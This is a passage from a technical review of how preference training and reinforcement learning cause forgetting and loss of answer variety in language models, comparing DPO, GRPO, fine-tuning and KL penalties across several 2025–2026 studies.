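The amount of training is the best-supported predictor of capability loss. In Lin and colleagues' runs, translation and reading comprehension kept falling as training continued. Kim and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the pairs, with about a twentieth as many updates, reduced Llama's average loss on helpfulness data from 5.4 to 2.1 points, and also reduced the loss in their other three comparisons. More training doesn't always do more damage, though. The score on Yuan's routing task fell to a low of 58.7% about halfway through training, then recovered slightly.

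The loss of ability also depends on which preference pairs the model is trained on. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs in three ways, divided each ordering into fifths and trained Llama on each fifth separately. One ordering used the *reference margin*, the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token under the reference model. Large gaps in either direction ranked high, but gaps in favour of the chosen answer counted three times as much. The table gives the average number of points lost on the five general tests.

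| Fifth of the data | By reference margin | By difference in length | By word overlap with general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

Pairs with a large reference margin did by far the most damage. Many of these are easy pairs, which the model already ranks correctly and has little to learn from. The top fifth by margin also contains pairs that the model ranks strongly the wrong way, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of easy pairs. It also covers only one model and one family of data.

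Unequal answer lengths distort DPO's comparison because it sums log-ratios over tokens. If the policy raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nats, a chosen answer of 300 tokens gains 3 nats and a rejected one of 100 tokens gains 1. The gap grows by 2 nats although the policy has learned nothing about quality.

Kim and colleagues combined the three measures to choose the safest 5% of pairs. On helpfulness, this cut the loss to 0.9 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen, compared with 2.1 and 1.1 for random pairs. Most of the improvement over training on everything therefore came from using less data. The selected pairs taught the preference at least as well as the full set, but this was measured only by the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, which is a poor guide to the quality of its own answers.

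A large DPO margin after training is a less reliable warning. Yuan cites Marco Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), which reports a correlation of −0.91 between margin and reasoning ability in a Llama model on logic tasks. But Pollanen varied β between runs, and β affects much besides the margin. In Yuan's runs, the average margin more than doubled after routing reached its low point, with no further harm. The margin also varied with the weights used to compute it. The same trained models averaged 7.1 with the 4-bit weights used in training and 2.95 with the original weights.

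The evidence is mixed on whether preference training harms abilities that its data doesn't resemble. Training on mathematical pairs improved mathematics and slightly reduced common sense, while training on general chat pairs reduced mathematics. But performance on Yuan's extraction task didn't suffer, even though none of the pairs covered it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, word overlap between the pairs and the general tests had no consistent effect on forgetting, although models learned the preference least well from the pairs most similar to those tests. Counting shared words is a crude measure of similarity, so it may miss whatever protects an ability.

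Narrow answer formats are more clearly at risk. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell in all four of Kim and colleagues' full runs and by 26 points in Sun and colleagues' safety training of Llama. Performance also fell on BoolQ and routing, which require short, fixed answers. Format doesn't fully explain these losses, because scores barely fell on the extraction task, which also required strict JSON.

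LoRA, which trains few parameters, does not reliably prevent capability loss either. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, DPO with LoRA kept the question-answering average at 85.0%. But in Sun and colleagues' longest safety training, which combined imitation and DPO, Llama's IFEval score fell to 43% when all parameters were trained and to 17% with LoRA.

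## 2025 to 2026: forgetting and narrowing under reinforcement learning

DPO and imitation usually train a policy on a fixed set of answers. PPO and GRPO are *on-policy*, meaning the policy learns from answers it has just written. In 2025, two teams found that on-policy training protects old abilities. Others then found settings in which models still forget a lot under reinforcement learning. Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers, so that it solves more problems on the first try but fewer when it has many tries.

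### Less forgetting at equal skill

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

A model that has learned more of the new task has often forgotten more too, so comparing one run of each method would be misleading. The team therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best ones at each level of skill on the new task. Language models trained with GRPO improved on the new task while their scores on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and programming, hardly changed, whereas fine-tuning lowered those scores as the models improved. The contrast was greatest in mathematics,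 where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp fall in the unrelated scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test to find out what predicts forgetting, because they needed far more training runs than were practical with language models. A three-layer network first learned to classify handwritten digits and clothing. It then trained on digits alone, and any label with the right parity counted as correct, so "0" or "8" was correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting on the clothing task, using about 500 trained networks per method. For each quantity, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic fit explained. The first three quantities compare outputs on the new task.

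| How the trained network differs from the starting one | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start ‖ trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight changes (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the activation changes (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

GRPO and fine-tuning fell on the same curve, so a network's KL divergence predicted its forgetting under either method. A developer can measure this divergence without any data from the old tasks. The *forward* KL, KL(start ‖ trained), was the best predictor. The *reverse* KL, KL(trained ‖ start), which is the usual penalty in preference training, did almost as well here.

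For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates, noting that the errors average zero. However, the errors of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so a zero average can't rule out a missing cause.

### Why on-policy training stays close

A new task usually has many solutions, and some are much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose any even label counts as correct for a picture of a 4, and the starting network gives each of the ten digit labels a probability of 10%, so it is right half the time. A policy that always answers "0" is perfect, but its KL divergence from the starting network is log 10 = 2.30 nats. A policy that gives each of the five even labels 20% is also perfect, and its divergence is only log 2 = 0.69 nats.

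The second policy is the closest to the starting model among those that are always right. In general, the closest always-right policy gives wrong answers zero probability and rescales the starting model's probabilities for the right ones. Its KL divergence from the starting model is −log p, where p is the starting model's chance of being right. It is also the limit of the KL-regularised optimum as β approaches zero, when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

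On-policy training tends towards this solution because it reinforces right answers roughly in proportion to how often the policy already writes them. Fine-tuning moves the policy towards whatever answers the examples contain, even if the model would rarely write them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeatedly keeping the right answers and refitting the policy to them leads to the perfect policy closest to the starting one. The proof requires each refit to be nearly complete and assumes a family of policies with a geometry that neural networks generally lack, so it describes a tendency and does not guarantee the outcome.

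If closeness protects old abilities, fine-tuning on the closest correct labels should protect them too. In the digit test, the team could calculate those labels exactly, and fine-tuning on this "oracle" set caused less forgetting than GRPO did. Fine-tuning on labels from a GRPO-trained network gave about the same result as GRPO. These experiments are the best evidence for the theory because they change the labels while keeping the training method the same, but they cover only the small network.

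GRPO also differs from fine-tuning in that it makes wrong answers less likely. To test whether this mattered, the team ran two other methods on the chemistry task. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, and it behaved like GRPO. The other, SimPO, also makes wrong answers less likely but uses a fixed dataset, and it behaved like fine-tuning. The protection therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

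### A correlation of 0.52

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle where the solver writes a calculation that reaches a target number. For fine-tuning, they kept only the correct examples written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models. "Lost" is the average fall on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests, so a negative number is a small gain.

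| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gained | Fine-tuning: lost | GRPO: gained | GRPO: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

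Some of the damage from fine-tuning is probably a change in how the model answers. After fine-tuning on Countdown puzzles, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, whereas a model that had only lost some knowledge would still win sometimes. After GRPO on the same puzzles, the win rate was 42.0%.

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained on instructions, so the penalty doesn't explain most of the protection.

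The two teams disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across 18 runs on their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting, which is an R² of 0.27 when squared. R² was 0.96 for the digit networks and 0.71 for Shenfeld and colleagues' language models. The comparison slightly favours the two higher values because they come from quadratic fits, which always match the data at least as well as the straight line a correlation assumes.

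Most of the gap probably comes from combining three tasks with very different KL scales. The KL divergences ranged from 0.4 to 48 nats on knowledge and from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown. GRPO moved a Llama model by 71 nats on Countdown with no loss elsewhere, while fine-tuning on knowledge moved a Qwen model by only 3 nats, yet it lost 14 points. Calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two (0.56 and 0.81 when squared). Each correlation is based on only six runs.

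Even within a task, KL divergence mainly distinguishes GRPO from fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers. In four of six comparisons between these runs and fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, the run with the higher KL forgot *less*. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which adds noise. The evidence supports using KL to compare very different methods on one task, but not setting a universal KL limit in nats.

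### Closest in theory, distant in practice

The smaller Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after fine-tuning on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, and its KL divergence was 39 nats. This is puzzling under the theory, because those answers are samples from the closest perfect policy, so training on them should do little harm.

A likely explanation is that the model learned the particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. It saw at most five of its own answers to each question and went through them twice. In the digit test, each picture has only ten possible labels, so a network has much less to memorise. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then did not become as good at the new task, even with more passes.

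When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers before each pass through the data, fine-tuning on those answers matched or exceeded the usual accuracy on the new task, with little or no forgetting. This requires sampling far less often than GRPO, which generates answers at every step.

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy data through the policy's distance from an ideal target policy, rather than from the starting model. Fine-tuning minimises KL(target ‖ policy), which is large if the policy rarely produces something the target often produces. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(policy ‖ target), which allows the policy to cover only one part of the target. That would seem to make reinforcement learning more likely to lose old abilities.

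The team simulated this with bell curves. One peak of the target represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the policy had a single peak, reinforcement learning did forget more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak compared with 0.64 for fine-tuning. When the policy had two peaks, fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reinforcement learning moved the spare peak to the new task and barely changed the old one. The team considers two peaks closer to a real language model, which already does many things. But when they moved the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to forget as well.

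### When reinforcement learning forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because they used old datasets that the models may have seen in pretraining, or covered a narrow range of tasks. They trained Qwen models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across the five tasks, measured on each task right after training on it and again after training on all five.

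| Method | Just after each task | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | −22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −6.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3% | 44.7% | −10.6 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −14.1 |
| CPO (the authors' method) | 69.7% | 67.3% | −2.4 |

Every form of reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning, but all the standard forms still caused a lot. The model's general abilities also declined. Its average across 11 scores on other image benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with fine-tuning.

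Luo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on the current task doesn't prevent forgetting and makes learning harder, but their figures are more favourable to it. The penalty reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.9 to 6.5 points in this model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the 2-billion-parameter one. Both models also learned less with it, slightly less in the larger model and seven points less in the smaller. As a result, the larger model finished 3.7 points higher with the penalty, and the smaller one 2.0 points lower.

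Their theoretical argument is that the penalty measures drift on the wrong prompts. If K is KL(old policy ‖ new policy) for whole answers, averaged over prompts from an *old* task, the average reward on that task can't fall by more than

B · √(K/2)

where B is the range of the reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, K = 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 points. No such limit follows from KL on the current task, which doesn't measure drift on other prompts. But the guarantee is weak, since at 2 nats per answer it allows a loss of 100 points. It shows that keeping K very small is enough to prevent forgetting, not that K is the best predictor of it.

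Developers often no longer have the old prompts, so CPO protects parameters instead. After each task, it marks the parameters that changed most and penalises later changes to them. Protecting a random set of the same size left the final average at 56.2%, about the same as plain GSPO, so the choice of parameters matters.

Other evidence suggests that drift on the current task does affect forgetting. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, taught a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model ten groups of image classes in sequence. Forgetting was 20 points with GRPO and 40 with fine-tuning. They found that equally correct answers to the same prompt could differ widely in their drift from the previous task's policy. In later tasks, when every answer to a prompt was correct, rewarding only those with below-average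 drift reduced forgetting, while rewarding only those with above-average drift increased it.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the drift directly. Their full method, RaPO, adds a bonus to each answer's reward:

0.5 · exp(−20 · drift)

where drift is the answer's average log-ratio of current to previous probability per token, with negative values set to zero. The bonus is 0.5 for an answer with no drift and 0.18 at 0.05 nats per token. It affects which of two correct answers the update favours. RaPO, which also smooths the scaling of advantages between tasks, cut forgetting to 4.7 points, while a standard KL term in the loss had only a modest effect.

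The amount of forgetting also depends on the new task. On one dataset, when only the style of the images changed and the classes stayed the same, forgetting was 0.3 points with GRPO and 1.3 points with fine-tuning.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found no link within GRPO runs between KL divergence and scores on an earlier task. This is weak evidence against a link, because they trained only one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, and its score on the earlier task, HellaSwag, stayed stable, so there was almost no loss to predict.

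The other method, evolution strategies, adds random noise to copies of the model, scores each copy's answers and moves the model towards the copies that did best. As training continued, KL divergence rose and the HellaSwag score fell by about 10% from its best value. The method uses no outside answers, so learning from a model's own attempts isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

Abdi and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and spread of the updates. Evolution strategies moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO did and changed nearly all of them, whereas about 95% of parameters barely changed under GRPO. The role of spread is doubtful, because Shenfeld and colleagues traced such sparse updates to a low-precision number format that rounds small changes away. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

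### First try against many tries

A model can keep its old abilities and still lose variety. Researchers usually test for this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. To estimate it, they sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random set of k contains at least one of them:

1 − (number of ways to choose k from the n − c wrong answers) / (number of ways to choose k from all n)

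If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Suppose a starting model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a test. After training, it solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other half.

| Tries per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 49% | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but the starting model is better if a program can generate 16 answers and check them all. The starting model is also a better base for further reinforcement learning, which can't reinforce a solution that the policy never generates.

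Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossover in 2025, according to Fetanat's *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Training improved the chance of success on the first try, but the starting models solved more problems when given many tries.

ProRL reported later that year that training for much longer can also bring gains at large numbers of tries. Its trained models solved some problems that the starting model never solved within the number of tries tested. This doesn't prove that the starting model couldn't solve them, because a model that fails 100 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 3%. The result still counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always narrows what a model can do in practice. The two findings are compatible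 if the outcome depends on the length of training, the problems and the safeguards used, such as ProRL's reference resets.

Fetanat also found gains at many tries, with GRPO raising the pass@32 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics by 28 to 33 points under each of five scoring methods. The starting score of 61% to 65% is surprisingly low for 32 tries at a test of mostly grade-school problems, so part of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish answers in a usable form. On programming, the starting model already scored above 95% with two judge models, which left too little room to measure a gain or a loss.

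### How training on correct answers can narrow a policy

Narrowing doesn't require a faulty reward. Suppose a policy solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. The closest perfect policy would keep the same ratio of A to B, at 75% and 25%. Ordinary gradient steps don't keep it. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a small step changes that score in proportion to

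π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where V is the average reward, here 0.8. The score of A rises by 0.12 units and that of B by only 0.04, because the policy writes A three times as often. By the time the policy is right about 99% of the time, it uses A for 90% of its answers and B for 9%.

The change does no harm on this problem, but the policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so it may also stop trying B on problems that only B can solve. KL divergence from the starting policy barely shows this narrowing, because it is 0.26 nats for the narrowed policy and 0.22 nats for the closest perfect policy. A policy can therefore stay close enough to the starting policy to keep most of its old abilities and still lose much of its variety.

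### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

According to Fetanat's summary, *The Choice of Divergence* (ICLR 2026) found that the usual reverse KL penalty can narrow the range of a model's answers, so that success on the first try improves while success over many tries declines.

The reason is that the two directions respond differently when an answer disappears. Suppose the reference model uses method A 75% of the time and method B 25%, and the policy gradually stops using B.

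| Policy's use of method B | Reverse KL(policy ‖ reference) | Forward KL(reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.01% | 0.29 | 1.74 |
| 0.0001% | 0.29 | 2.89 |

The reverse KL rises little when the policy drops a familiar answer. Abandoning B completely raises it by only −log 0.75, or 0.29 nats. The forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, a quarter of which use B, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability of B approaches zero.

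However, if A and B earn the same reward, the best policy under either penalty keeps them in the reference model's ratio, so the reverse penalty doesn't actively favour narrowing. The penalties differ in how strongly they resist when training pushes the policy away from that ratio.

Forward KL is better than reverse KL at preserving familiar answers, but it does much less to stop the policy from adopting a hack that the reference model almost never writes. A developer who wants both protections may need to combine the two penalties.

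GRPO usually applies its KL penalty by adding the k3 estimator to the loss. At each token, this penalty has the gradient of the *forward* KL, which may be why it left answers more varied in *A Comedy of Estimators*. But it acts only on tokens the policy samples, so once B has almost disappeared from the policy's samples, the penalty rarely pulls the policy back towards it.

A more dependable way to penalise the forward KL is to sample answers from the reference model, because

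KL(reference ‖ policy) = constant − average of log π(y) over the reference model's answers

Minimising this is the same as training the policy to imitate the reference model's answers alongside reinforcement learning. It keeps B in the training data even after the policy stops using it, but also preserves the reference model's mistakes.

### What carries over to preference training

The benefit of on-policy data comes from how the policy learns, so it probably extends to PPO and GRPO with a learned reward. The SimPO result suggests that training on fixed pairs lacks this protection, which fits the alignment tax that several teams measured after DPO. However, the pairs in that experiment were correct and incorrect chemistry answers, and real preferences are noisier. The protection is also limited, since InstructGPT lost some abilities despite on-policy training and a KL penalty. A policy that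 stays close enough to its starting point to keep all its old abilities may still give worse answers if a learned reward gives high scores to a bad habit it already had.

Narrowing may be a greater risk with learned rewards, because two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score. In the KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.04, a meaningless lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the probability of one answer relative to the other by 12, and at β = 0.01 the factor is 22,000. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, where users may value variety for its own sake. Pass@k can't measure this loss of variety directly, because it needs a test of which answers are correct.

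Later training can also erase what a model learned in preference training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters for safety using GRPO, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics with a range of settings. Rewards for safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token. Larger models degraded less.

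Their remedy changes the first stage instead of the second. It trains the policy to keep a high reward even under the worst change that a later stage could make within a KL limit. This is equivalent to replacing the average reward with

−λ · log(average of exp(−reward/λ))

which gives low-scoring answers extra weight. With λ = 0.5, a policy that always earns 0.9 is worth 0.9, while one that earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise is worth only 0.75, although their averages are equal. In a test on models trained for mathematics and then fine-tuned on programming, the method kept 22% higher accuracy on MATH than GRPO.
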